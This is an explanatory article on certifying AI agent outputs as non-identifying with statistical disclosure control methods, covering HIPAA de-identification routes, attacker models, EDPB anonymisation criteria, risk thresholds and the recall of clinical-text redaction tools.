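# Certifying AI Agent Outputs as Non-Identifying with the Methods of Statistical Disclosure Control

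## What it means to certify text as non-identifying

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that census bureaus, hospitals and other keepers of personal records use to measure and limit what published data reveal about individual people. Government statisticians developed most of these methods for tables and for files of records in rows and columns. Some of these record-keepers now also use language-model agents, which are programs that read files, use tools and report what they find in ordinary prose. An agent output is any text that such an agent passes to someone outside the setting that holds the personal data. This includes reports, replies and the queries that the agent types into a web search engine, because the search company is also an outsider.

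A certificate here is a documented statement that specific outputs, given to specific recipients, carry no more than a specified risk of identification by specified attackers. Without naming the recipients and attackers, the claim is indefinite, because the risk depends on what they already know. A researcher on another continent may be unable to tell who a patient is from a paragraph about her, while her neighbour recognises her at once.

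### What de-identification buys under HIPAA

American health law gives the clearest motive for certifying text as non-identifying. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits how health-care providers, health plans and their contractors may use and disclose health information that identifies a patient. Once the information is de-identified, the rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule. Its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two methods and states that both leave a very small risk of identification.

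*Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal regulations, sets out both routes. Under Safe Harbor, the simpler one, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, all places smaller than a state (with an exception for the first three digits of most ZIP codes), every part of a date except the year, and ages over 89. The last item is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

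Besides removing the 18 listed identifiers, the holder must have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS takes this to mean clear and direct knowledge. A hospital fails this test if it leaves "former president of the State University" in a patient's record, even though occupation is not on the list. Merely having read studies about re-identification does not count as actual knowledge, because HHS does not expect holders to presume that everyone who receives the data has the skill to re-identify people.

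Expert determination, the other route, relies on an expert instead of a checklist. The expert must have "appropriate knowledge of and experience with" accepted statistical and scientific methods for making information non-identifying. Applying those methods, the expert must determine that "the risk is very small" that "an anticipated recipient" could use the information, "alone or in combination with other reasonably available information", to identify a person the information is about. The expert must also document the methods and results that justify the finding.

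Certifying a text mostly means deciding how those few phrases apply to it. The rule does not define "very small" numerically or set an expiry date for the finding. The finding depends on who the "anticipated recipient" is, so the same text can pass for one audience and fail for another. Whether information is "reasonably available" depends on price and effort as well as on law. HHS notes that a voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, which made the same data riskier to share in North Carolina. An attacker who can have an AI agent search the web can easily get more information than the recipients HHS had in mind in 2012. The standard's wording is broad enough to account for this, but Safe Harbor's mostly is not. A certifier of agent outputs will therefore usually make something like an expert determination, even where the law allows Safe Harbor.

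If the holder of de-identified information or its contractor identifies the subject, HHS treats the information as protected again. This affects anyone who plans to test a text by trying to identify the people in it.

### The census bureau's two duties

Expert determination borrows from an older practice that, according to HHS, developed partly at the Census Bureau. Section 9 of the law reproduced on the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page forbids the bureau's officers and employees to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. Section 214 sets the penalty for wrongful disclosure at up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. Read literally, section 9 is stricter than HIPAA because it makes no allowance for a very small risk.

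The bureau also aims to publish as much information about the country's people and economy as its duty of confidentiality and its quality standards permit, but every added detail makes some respondent a little easier to identify. Its methods balance publication against confidentiality. Coarsening replaces a value with a vaguer one, such as an age with an age range. Suppression withholds the value. Noise infusion changes values at random. For the 2020 census, the bureau used a form of noise infusion called differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on one person's influence on the published figures.

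The balance is in dispute. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise infusion from the Census Bureau's statistical products, made coarsening the preferred method and left suppression as a last resort. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the change to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trusted. It acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can remove detail about small areas and small groups, where the confidentiality risk is highest. Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, objects in *An American privacy emergency* (2026) that the order will lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Many others in the field cosigned the piece. The order binds the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but not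 a hospital's expert, who may still use any of the three methods.

### Identifiers, k and the two kinds of disclosure

Suppose a small clinic publishes a list of all five patients it treated last month. The patients are invented, and the last two columns are a certifier's notes, which the clinic would not publish.

| Row | Age | Sex | Town | Diagnosis | k | Risk (1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
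| 1 | 30–39 | Female | Ashby | Asthma | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 30–39 | Female | Ashby | Migraine | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 50–59 | Male | Ashby | Diabetes | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 50–59 | Male | Ashby | Diabetes | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 80–89 | Female | Colby | Hip fracture | 1 | 1 |

The clinic has deleted the patients' names and record numbers. These are direct identifiers, details that identify a person by themselves. Age, sex and town are quasi-identifiers, which don't identify anyone alone but can in combination. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that sex, birth date and postal code together single out between 63 and 87 percent of the US population. Whether a detail is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier also depends on the setting. A date of birth is normally a quasi-identifier, but *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*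 (2026) points out that it can work as a direct identifier within a small group.

Re-identification means correctly linking a named person to a record or text from which the name was removed. The usual method is a linkage attack, in which the attacker matches details in the release to another source that includes names. HHS gives the example of a voter register that lists birth date, sex and ZIP code. The attack requires details that distinguish the person, a source that includes names, and a way to relate the two.

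The value k is the number of people who fit the identifying details. Someone who knows that a neighbour, a woman in her thirties from Ashby, visited the clinic last month will find two rows that fit her. A random guess between them has a 1/k chance of being right, here one half. In row 5, k is 1, so there is no need to guess.

The value of k depends on whom one counts. The attacker above could count within the table because she knew that her neighbour was in it. An attacker without that knowledge would have to count every woman in her thirties in Ashby, and k would probably be much larger. HHS describes a data set with a single 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live, so k is 1 when counted in the data set and 5 when counted in the region. Also, 1/k is the chance that a *random* guess is correct, and an attacker who has seen the neighbour use an inhaler will have a better than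 one-half chance.

Rows 3 and 4 show a harm that k does not measure. Anyone who knows that a certain man in his fifties from Ashby was a patient learns that he has diabetes, without finding out which row is his. This is attribute disclosure, which means learning a fact about a person from a release, whether or not one finds that person's record. Pilán and colleagues give a court example in which every case involving people of one nationality ends in the same verdict. They also observe that privacy regulations are mainly concerned with re-identification. This is true of the HIPAA standard quoted above, since its test is whether a recipient could identify someone. A certificate that copies its wording therefore does not rule out the disclosure in rows 3 and 4, and whoever issues it should tell the reader so.

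### The veterinarian, and three kinds of output

Suppose a hospital's agent, asked for a short prose account of an unusual case, writes that a woman aged 40 to 44, a large-animal veterinarian in a county of 60,000 people, was treated last spring for Q fever. (Q fever is a bacterial infection that people mostly catch from sheep, goats and cattle.) Suppose also that the recipient knows which county the agent means.

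The sentence contains no direct identifier, and the agent has already coarsened the woman's age. It still fails Safe Harbor because a county is smaller than a state and "last spring" is more precise than a year, though these details have little to do with what makes the sentence striking. If the agent replaced the county with the state and the season with the year, the sentence would still describe a large-animal veterinarian in her early forties with Q fever. Safe Harbor allows her age band, and her occupation is not on its list of identifiers. Whether the revised sentence passes depends on the list's catch-all item and on what the hospital actually knows, and a veterinarian is a much less clear case than a university president. Expert determination addresses the risk of identification more directly, by considering who will read the sentence, what they could look up, and how likely they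 are to find her name.

This output is a *summary about one person*, and the certifier judges how hard it is to identify that person.

The agent might instead have produced a *description of a group*, for instance that the hospital treated four people for Q fever last spring and that all of them worked with livestock. Such text is often harmless. HHS gives the example of a health plan's report that its members' average age is 45, which is not protected information. The text becomes risky when the group is small or its members are all alike, because a reader who knows one of the four patients can apply to that person whatever is true of all four. The main risk is attribute disclosure, which a count of how many people fit one person's details may not detect.

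A *series of answers to questions* is even harder to certify. A user asks the agent how many patients had Q fever last spring, and the agent answers four. The user then asks how many of them were not veterinarians, and the agent answers three. Each answer is only a count, but subtracting one from the other reveals that exactly one veterinarian had the disease. HHS has faced the same problem with data files. An expert may approve two versions of one data set, such as one with detailed locations and rough ages and another with rough locations and exact ages, but only after making sure nobody can combine them to identify a patient. The certifier likewise has to consider all the agent's answers together, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

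### How prose differs from a table

A table has labelled columns, which *A Review of Anonymization for Healthcare Data* (2021) sorts into direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes. An expert can then count rows. Prose has no columns, but HHS applies the same standard to free text as to database fields. Its examples show how awkward this is. In a clinical note, "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. If "Newark, NJ" stands alone in a patient's intake notes, it might refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car crash, and HHS allows the hospital to keep it because nobody can tell which. That rule is reasonable for a hospital clerk, but an attacker can try all three readings.

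No one has a complete list of the details that could help identify a person in a text. Pilán and colleagues call the possible types of these quasi-identifiers unbounded, and attempts to list them support this. In *Beyond De-Identification* (2025), Baroud, Raithel and colleagues took 100 hospital discharge summaries with the direct identifiers already removed and marked whatever else might help to identify the patient. They found 6,199 such passages, about 62 per summary. Nearly two thirds were expressions of time, and another 23 percent mentioned hospital units or staff. Only 59 concerned a patient's social, economic or criminal history, but the researchers regard rare details of this sort as potentially the most revealing because they quickly shrink the pool of possible people. Their scheme has nine categories, including "other", and they warn against treating it as complete.

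Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*, examined about 89,000 discharge summaries from three Scottish hospitals and identified six categories of revealing detail, including unusual diseases and events, mental health, and contact with the police. The two lists overlap only partly. The veterinarian's job clearly fits Baroud and colleagues' scheme, while her Q fever fits more naturally into the Scottish one. Casey and colleagues also found that the risks clustered. When one kind of revealing detail appeared in a sentence, others often followed in subsequent reports, a pattern that a certifier who clears sentences one at a time will miss.

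Phrasing can also reveal identifying details indirectly. Baroud and colleagues invented several examples for their scheme, including "he turned 18 right before COVID started", which gives an approximate date of birth without containing a date, and "lives in prison", which comes close to being an address. People disagree about such passages even when they are looking for them. The two annotators in that study scored 0.87 for overall agreement, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.41 for the category containing these indirect descriptions. Casey and colleagues' annotators could not settle whether "the police found the patient" mentions an occupation in any sense that affects privacy. An agent told to leave out a veterinarian's job and the season could still write that she fell ill after a fortnight of lambing calls. A filter for job titles and dates would remove nothing from that sentence, but most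 readers in a farming county would infer both the job and the season.

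## Setting the attacker, the recipients and the acceptable risk

Whether anyone can name the veterinarian from a sentence about lambing calls depends on who reads it. So before measuring the risk, a certifier has to decide who will receive the sentence, who might try to identify her and how, and what chance of success is acceptable.

These decisions come first because every measurement depends on them. The 25-year-old man's k, for example, was either 1 or 5 depending on how they were made. A certifier who chooses the attacker after counting can often find one against whom the text passes.

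### Recipients and what they can look up

The HIPAA standard concerns identification by "an anticipated recipient" using "reasonably available information". OCR, the HHS office behind the 2012 guidance, expects the expert to define a "very small" risk according to what that recipient can do. The recipient of a data file is often a single research group. An agent's text can reach more people, because the user who asked for it may forward it to colleagues and anything the agent posts online can reach everyone. A certificate that names only the user as the recipient no longer covers the text once the user forwards it.

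OCR offers three factors for judging how risky a detail is:

- **Replicability** is how consistently the detail recurs in connection with the person. A birth date never changes, while a blood glucose reading differs from one test to the next.
- **Availability of data sources** is whether some outside source holds both the detail and the person's name, and who may consult it. Birth and marriage registers do, but laboratory reports rarely leave the health-care system with a name attached.
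- **Distinguishability** is how far the detail sets the person apart. Sex, full birth date and postal code together single out most US residents, but by an estimate that OCR cites, year of birth, gender and a three-digit ZIP code are unique for only about 0.04 percent.

A detail is most dangerous when it stays true over time, outsiders can find it in other sources, and few people share it. A set of laboratory values may belong to only one patient in the country, but an outsider usually has nothing to match it with. The veterinarian's job meets all three conditions. She will still be a veterinarian next year, her practice's website probably gives her name, and a county of 60,000 has few people who treat cattle for a living. Her Q fever is harder to assess, because no public register lists it but her clients may know why she cancelled their appointments.

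The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which publishes reports of drug trials, uses a nearly identical list. However, EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* replaces the availability of data sources with "knowability", which means that the attacker must know the detail about the person. Knowability is the better test for prose, because much of what makes a story recognisable is remembered by people who were there but not recorded in any register.

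### Who might try

Specialists in health data commonly distinguish three attackers, whose names have little to do with the actual professions. The *prosecutor* is looking for a particular person and knows that this person is in the data, like the neighbour who knew about the clinic visit. Against a prosecutor, k is the number of people in the data who fit the description. The *journalist* doesn't know who is in the data and wants to name anyone at all, to show that it can be done. Against a journalist, k is the number of people in the wider population who fit the description, which is usually larger. The *marketer* wants to name as many people as possible and accepts some mistakes, so the relevant measure is the average success rate.

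The EMA describes four scenarios for published trial reports, and they don't match these names exactly. An organisation with a financial interest in naming many participants is a marketer. An academic who wants to embarrass the data holder by naming any one participant is a journalist in the technical sense, whereas a newspaper pursuing one well-known participant is closer to a prosecutor. The fourth scenario is a reader who happens to open a report about someone they know well. This reader isn't trying to identify anyone, but may be the most likely threat for prose about local people.

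The choice between prosecutor and journalist can change the result for the same text. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) let a company count k among the patients of a single trial, the patients in the same sponsor's similar trials, the patients in all similar trials, or all patients in a geographic area. Using a wider group tends to raise k and lower the measured risk. For an agent's summary, the narrowest count covers the records that the agent could have been describing, since the text may mention only one patient. The prosecutor's count is the safer default because a reader of a hospital agent's output usually knows that it concerns the hospital's patients, and may well know that a certain person was one of them.

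The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a single attacker instead. Its "motivated intruder" is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but starts with no prior knowledge. The intruder searches the internet, libraries and public records and asks people who might know more, but has no specialist hacking skills and doesn't break into buildings. This standard is practical because a certifier can give the description to a tester and see whether they can identify anyone. But the neighbour does have prior knowledge, so the certifier has to consider that attacker separately.

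### The European draft on anonymisation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts anonymous information, much as HIPAA exempts de-identified information. On July 7, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace a 2014 opinion. The EDPB took comments until October 30 and had not published a final version by early December, so a certifier can use the draft as evidence of regulators' thinking but not as settled guidance.

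Under the draft, the chance of identification must be "insignificant" but need not be zero, and the same information can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without finding their name. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them.

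The EDPB allows two ways to run the assessment. In the *contextual* approach, the certifier works out what each relevant party could realistically do. This follows the law most closely, but the certifier may overlook something a party can do and wrongly call the text anonymous. In the *simplified* approach, the certifier ignores differences between parties and asks whether anyone could identify a person using any of the means. The likely mistake here is treating harmless text as personal. A certifier can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one only for the attacks found this way.

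Either way, the certifier tests the information against three criteria.

**No record isolation** means that no combination of details is unique to one person. Prose will nearly always fail this criterion. Baroud and colleagues found about 62 indirectly revealing passages per discharge summary, and two patients are unlikely to share them all.

**No linkage** means that nobody can match a record to other data about the same person. The EDPB expects answers to an opinion survey to pass if they include no demographic details, because nobody is likely to have recorded the same answers elsewhere. The veterinarian's summary fails because someone could match it to her practice's website.

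**No inference** means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person, and a meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. To check this dependence, the EDPB suggests producing the release with and without the person's record. If the conclusion follows equally well from both versions, it comes from knowledge about people in general. This test suits agents unusually well because a certifier can remove one patient's record and repeat the request. An agent may word its answer differently each time, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each version.

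The inference criterion covers the attribute disclosure that HIPAA's wording leaves out. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can subtract to find that the sixth earns €70,000, just as subtraction exposed the one veterinarian with Q fever.

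Information that passes all three criteria is anonymous. Information that fails one may still be anonymous, but the certifier must then examine whether the failure would let anyone single out a person. Prose rarely passes the isolation test, so its certifier will usually have to do this further analysis.

The draft has no section on free text. The closest it comes is its account of a case in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. The release was meant for journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than the average person, so the court had to consider what those journalists could find out. By the same reasoning, a certifier of an agent's public posts should assume that at least some readers are good at research.

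The EDPB also considers parties well beyond the intended recipients, including friends and neighbours, rogue employees, unethical companies, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, though not all of them are relevant in every case. HIPAA's "anticipated recipient" is narrower, so a certificate written for both legal systems has to meet the EDPB's wider test.

### Where the numbers come from

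Neither HHS nor the EDPB defines its standard numerically. Experts commonly use a threshold for 1/k of 0.2 (k = 5), 0.09 (k = 11) or 0.05 (k = 20).

EMA recommends a threshold of 0.09, which it calls conservative, for the trial reports it publishes under its Policy 0070. It cites a 2015 US Institute of Medicine report on sharing trial data and "the available precedents for public release of health data". It doesn't name the precedents in that passage, but one rule that gives the same figure comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare in the United States. The agency bars users of its data from publishing a table cell that counts between one and ten people. The smallest nonzero count they may publish is therefore 11, and 1/11 is 0.0909.

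Health Canada encourages the same threshold, according to the EMA form instructions, which serve both agencies. EMA revised its guidance in 2025, but its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance on the implementation’* (2025) lists no new threshold. The 2016 guidelines from Ontario's privacy commissioner (IPC Ontario) take a similar approach, in which the data holder chooses a release model and an acceptable threshold before measuring the risk in the data. BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025) describes an update to them, but this too is a guide to structured data, meaning tables and databases.

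The 0.09 threshold now used for trial reports probably descends from a rule about small cells in tables. EMA justifies it by precedent, not by evidence that a one-in-eleven chance of exposure is harmless. It is still useful as a shared convention, because it stops each data holder from choosing whatever figure its text already meets. A certifier who adopts it should call it a convention and write "k of at least 11" in the certificate instead of 0.09, because 1/11 is slightly more than 0.09 and a group of exactly 11 would fail on a strict reading.

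The threshold already applies to some prose, namely the narratives about individual patients in trial reports. The EMA instructions forbid companies to black out these narratives entirely. They also call for a list of the identifiers that the company included in its risk calculation and those it left out. This list matters more than the measured risk, because a value of 0.09 covers only the details the company counted, and an attacker can use any other detail in the narrative.

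EMA accepts that a higher risk may be tolerable when the holder shares data privately under security and contractual controls. By that logic, a threshold of 0.2 may be defensible for text that stays inside a locked research system but not for the same text on a web page.

### Maximum and average risk

A threshold also needs a rule for combining the risks of different people. In the five-row clinic table, four patients had a risk of one half and the fifth had a risk of 1, so the *maximum risk* is 1 and the *average risk* is 0.6.

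The gap can be much wider in a large collection. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 summaries. In 990 of them the description fits 100 people, and in the other ten it fits only the patient. The average risk is about 0.02, which is below the strictest of the three common thresholds. Yet ten patients have no protection, and the large-animal veterinarian with Q fever is likely to be among them.

Average risk describes a marketer who attacks everyone without choosing. It's a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can see which summaries are unusual, which is often obvious in prose. EMA advises using maximum risk for public release. OCR likewise expects the expert to look for the record most vulnerable to identification, and the EDPB considers a data set anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it. But an agent's most revealing summary may be one it hasn't written yet, so a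 certifier can estimate how often such summaries will occur but can't inspect them all in advance.

### The chance that anyone tries

Some experts multiply 1/k by the probability that somebody tries to identify the patient. Datavant's *A More Practical Approach to HIPAA Expert Determination* defines the probability of re-identification as the probability of success given a threat, times the probability of the threat. Datavant, which sells expert determinations, counts access controls and other safeguards as evidence that an attempt is less likely. It reports that one data set with information about deceased patients failed the traditional thresholds but passed under this model because of strict controls.

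Taking the setting into account makes sense, because a file in a monitored research system is safer than the same file on a public website, and a method that ignores the difference will remove useful detail unnecessarily. But estimates of the chance of an attempt are mostly guesswork. People who identify a patient out of curiosity seldom announce it, so there is little data on how often they try. Suppose a summary fits two people and an expert puts the chance of an attempt at 10 percent. The combined risk is 0.05, and the summary passes a strict threshold. If the true chance of an attempt is 50 percent, the risk is 0.25 and the summary fails even the loosest of the three thresholds.

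The EDPB warns against relying on a "lack of motivation", since motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. But it lets the certifier weigh what an identification would be worth to someone against its costs and risks. EMA is stricter because it in effect assumes that somebody will try to identify trial participants. Its terms of use forbid readers to do this, but EMA still assumes that no controls protect a public release, and it compares 1/k directly with the threshold.

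A certificate can state the chance that an attempt would succeed separately from the assumed chance that someone makes one. Anyone who distrusts the assumed figure can then replace it with their own.

### A threshold for an agent that keeps writing

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 patient summaries, each of which exactly meets the 0.09 threshold, and attackers try to identify the patient in 1 percent of them. Of these 1,000 attempts, about 90 (1,000 × 0.09) identify the right patient. In the other 910 or so, the attackers settle on the wrong person, who may then be rumoured to have the patient's illness.

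| Threshold | k | Correct identifications if attackers try 1% of summaries | If they try all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 0.09 | 11 | 90 | 9,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 50 | 5,000 |

Every one of these summaries meets its threshold, because the threshold limits the risk to each patient, not the number of patients attackers identify. If 0.09 were only the average risk, attackers could identify even more patients. In the extreme case, 9,000 summaries would identify the patient with certainty and the rest would reveal nothing. Attackers who could pick out those 9,000 would then succeed in all 1,000 attempts.

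A lucky guess arguably isn't an identification, and the EDPB gives this view some support. In one of its examples, an attacker infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful attack. By that reasoning, the 90 correct names are harmless as long as the attackers can't tell them from the 910 wrong ones, but that protection ends once they find a way to check.

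A threshold works better for a data file because the file is finite. The expert sees every record before release and knows how many people are at risk, whereas an agent keeps adding to that number. To keep the expected number of correct identifications below one in the example above, each summary would need a risk under 0.001, or a k above 1,000. For a million summaries, k would have to exceed 10,000. Few informative sentences about a patient with Q fever could meet that standard. The practical alternative is to certify a limited number of outputs and state in the certificate both the risk per summary and the total number of identifications the hospital is prepared to accept.

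The same patient may also appear in many outputs. *Analyse critique de De-identification Guidelines for structured data* (Rapports minoritaires, 2026) objects that Ontario's k-based model is hard to apply when one person appears in several places in a database. An agent that answers questions about the same patients every week creates this situation. The EDPB defines a record as all the information known to relate to one person, wherever it appears in the data. If a reader can tell that ten answers concern the same veterinarian, k is therefore the number of people who fit all ten.

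### When any recipient has an AI agent

In the past, most recipients would not have known how to run a linkage attack, and a certifier could reasonably give this some weight. An AI agent with web search removes much of the difference in skill between recipients. The EDPB lists special-purpose AI agents among the techniques a certifier should consider, and expects agentic AI to make attacks cheaper and quicker. It also says AI may speed up the gathering of public information from scattered sources, which could significantly widen the means reasonably likely to be used.

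Recipients still differ in their access to private information, so a certifier should describe them by what they know and which closed records they can open, and assume that all of them can search the public web well. In terms of OCR's three factors, an AI agent does not change how stable or distinctive a detail is, but it makes the matching sources much easier to find.

An attacker's use of an AI agent also changes both halves of the multiplication model. A risk of 1/11 assumes the attacker guesses at random among eleven people. An agent can look up all eleven and discard those who don't fit some further detail in the text, perhaps one the certifier never counted. The true chance of success may then be far above 0.09, and only testing will show by how much. An attempt also takes less effort, so the assumption that attackers try 1 percent of summaries becomes hard to defend. One recipient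 could have an agent work through the whole collection. Even if the agent guesses at random, this gives the 9,000 correct identifications in the table's last column at the 0.09 threshold.

Keeping the text away from people who know the patient also does little to prevent identification. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that barring relatives from receiving a genetic data set doesn't prevent others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify someone in it. Similarly, if a neighbour has written online about the veterinarian's illness, a stranger's AI agent can find the post and use it to identify the veterinarian in the hospital's summary, even if the neighbour never sees that summary.

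Regulators faced this problem when the European Commission was preparing to make Google's parent company share search records with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer web search. In a May 2026 letter to the Commission, EDPB chair Talus (2026) wrote that including chatbots would probably affect the means reasonably likely to be used for re-identification. Under the letter, the holder may use contracts to reduce the risk that remains after altering the data, but not as a substitute for altering it. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports a lawyer's objection that this is too lenient and conflicts with the board's own guidance.

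A hospital might likewise make recipients promise not to give its summaries to an AI agent. The EDPB wants such measures to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable, and the hospital would have trouble verifying what a recipient pastes into a chatbot at home. The certifier can mention the promise in the certificate, but should assume some recipients will break it when setting the threshold.

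## Finding and removing identifying details in text

Once the certifier has settled on recipients, attackers and a threshold, the hospital can start editing. The usual order is to find the direct identifiers, then the quasi-identifiers, and then delete, generalise or replace each one. NAV's *Evaluating the risk of sharing a de-identified text*, a guide from Norway's labour and welfare administration, treats assessing the remaining risk as a separate step after editing. The two steps are easy to confuse because detection tools come with an accuracy score that looks like a measure of safety.

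### The 18 identifiers in running text

Twelve of Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers are numbers or addresses, such as telephone numbers, record numbers and email addresses. Most have a recognisable format, so a few lines of code can find them. Fingerprints and photographs rarely occur in prose. The other four are names, places, dates and a catch-all for any other unique characteristic. To find these, a tool has to interpret the sentence to some degree, because "May" can be a month, a patient's name or a verb.

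*Automatic end-to-end De-identification* (Yogarajan, Pfahringer and Mayo, 2019) reviewed 18 de-identification tools. On a measure that combines missed identifiers with false alarms, at least one tool scored 0.95 or more for every HIPAA category in the test data except fax numbers and device identifiers, which hardly appeared. No tool reached 0.95 for occupation. HIPAA doesn't require removing occupations, but the organisers of two research competitions had added the category as an extra safeguard.

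### Dictionaries, trained models and language models

Recall and precision measure how well a detection tool works. Recall is the share of a text's identifying details that the tool finds, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are identifying.

The oldest tools combine format rules with dictionaries of names and places. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early one reached a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.75 on English nursing notes. In another language, its recall was 0.76 at best and its precision 0.23. A psychiatric hospital trust in London reaches 0.98 on both measures by giving its tool each patient's name from the record. An agent's certifier can use the same method if the hospital logs which records the agent opened.

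Trained models learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, and they use the surrounding words to judge whether "May" is a patient's name. They can fail badly on notes unlike those they learned from. In a test by Moore and colleagues, a model trained on one collection of hospital notes found 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97 percent. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) cites this result as a reason to try general-purpose language models, which need only written instructions and perhaps some examples.

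Burkin's toolkit runs several detectors side by side on a computer inside the hospital and removes whatever any of them flags. If one detector crashes, the toolkit returns nothing, because a crash could otherwise pass for a clean note. These were the results during development, on intensive-care notes containing 844 identifiers:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules alone | 25.7% | 87.1% |
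| Trained clinical model alone | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model alone | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Trained model and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The trained model mostly contributed place names that the language model had missed, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. On a separate set of notes with 889 identifiers, the full combination missed 10 and the best rival trained model missed 35. An old rule-based tool with lists made for those notes missed 24, but the difference between it and the full combination was not statistically significant.

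Burkin also asked the language model to check its own findings, and the model rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers. A hospital that has its agent double-check a redaction may therefore make it worse. The notes all came from one Boston hospital and contained realistic fake identifiers. Burkin counted an identifier as found if the tool flagged any part of it, which is a generous standard. *Morpheus* (2026) reports that the Morpheus tool for Greek clinical notes did not fully remove 141 hospital names. Only a fragment survived in 108 of those cases, but a fragment may be enough for a local reader to identify the hospital.

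### Deleting, generalising and replacing

Each way of editing a detail has a counterpart in the methods that statisticians use for tables. Here they are applied to the veterinarian's job:

| Edit | "Large-animal veterinarian" becomes | Counterpart in tables | Difference in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "[removed]" | Suppression | Nearby words may give the answer away |
| Generalisation | "a person who works with livestock" | Coarser categories | There is no fixed scale of categories |
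| Replacement | "a dairy farmer" | Swapping | The account may become false |

A reader can sometimes work out a suppressed table cell from the row and column totals. In prose, the clue to a removed detail is more often a stray phrase such as "lambing calls", which the certifier can't locate by arithmetic. Ages and places are straightforward to generalise because they have natural ranges and regions, but someone has to choose the broader category for an occupation such as veterinarian. If a veterinarian has Q fever, calling her a "health professional" would be accurate but would hide the reason she caught it.

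Swapping exchanges values between similar records, so that a reader can't be sure whose value they are looking at, but the overall totals stay the same. Replacing a detail in prose has no such safeguard. If a Q fever patient's occupation is changed to dairy farmer, a doctor who reads the report will learn something untrue about the case.

Replacement works better for names, which seldom matter medically. A name the tool misses is obviously real if the tool has blacked out the others, but it blends in if the tool has replaced them with plausible fake names. Ford and colleagues report two studies in which readers, even clinicians reading their own notes, found it nearly impossible to pick out the real names. Neither study gave readers an AI agent that could look up every name in the text, a case that a later section discusses. The tool also has to use the same fake name for the same person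 throughout, and Yogarajan and colleagues note that researchers have worked on replacement much less than on detection.

### Why average recall misleads

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 summaries with two names each, and a tool finds 99 percent of the names, missing about 200 of the 20,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that a summary keeps at least one real name is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, so about 199 summaries still contain one. With ten names per summary and the same 99 percent recall, about 956 summaries would still contain a real name.

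In practice, misses tend to cluster. A tool that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time. Fewer summaries may be affected than if misses were independent, but they will belong to the patients whose names are easiest to look up.

Averaging across kinds of detail hides even more. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes another de-identification tool, explains that overall recall is the sum of each category's recall multiplied by that category's share of the identifiers, so common categories dominate. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) compared several tools on hospital notes containing 1,463 dates and 31 mentions of a profession. The study's own tool found every patient name but only 72.7 percent of the professions, and two other tools found no professions. Missing all 31 lowers a tool's overall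 recall by about one percentage point at most, even though a missed profession is what matters for the veterinarian.

### From recall to a probability of identification

A certificate needs the probability that an attacker identifies a patient, which recall alone doesn't give. In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) developed a way to convert recall into this probability. They assume that each patient has one document and that the details the tool catches carry no further risk. Several of them had a financial interest in a company that develops de-identification software.

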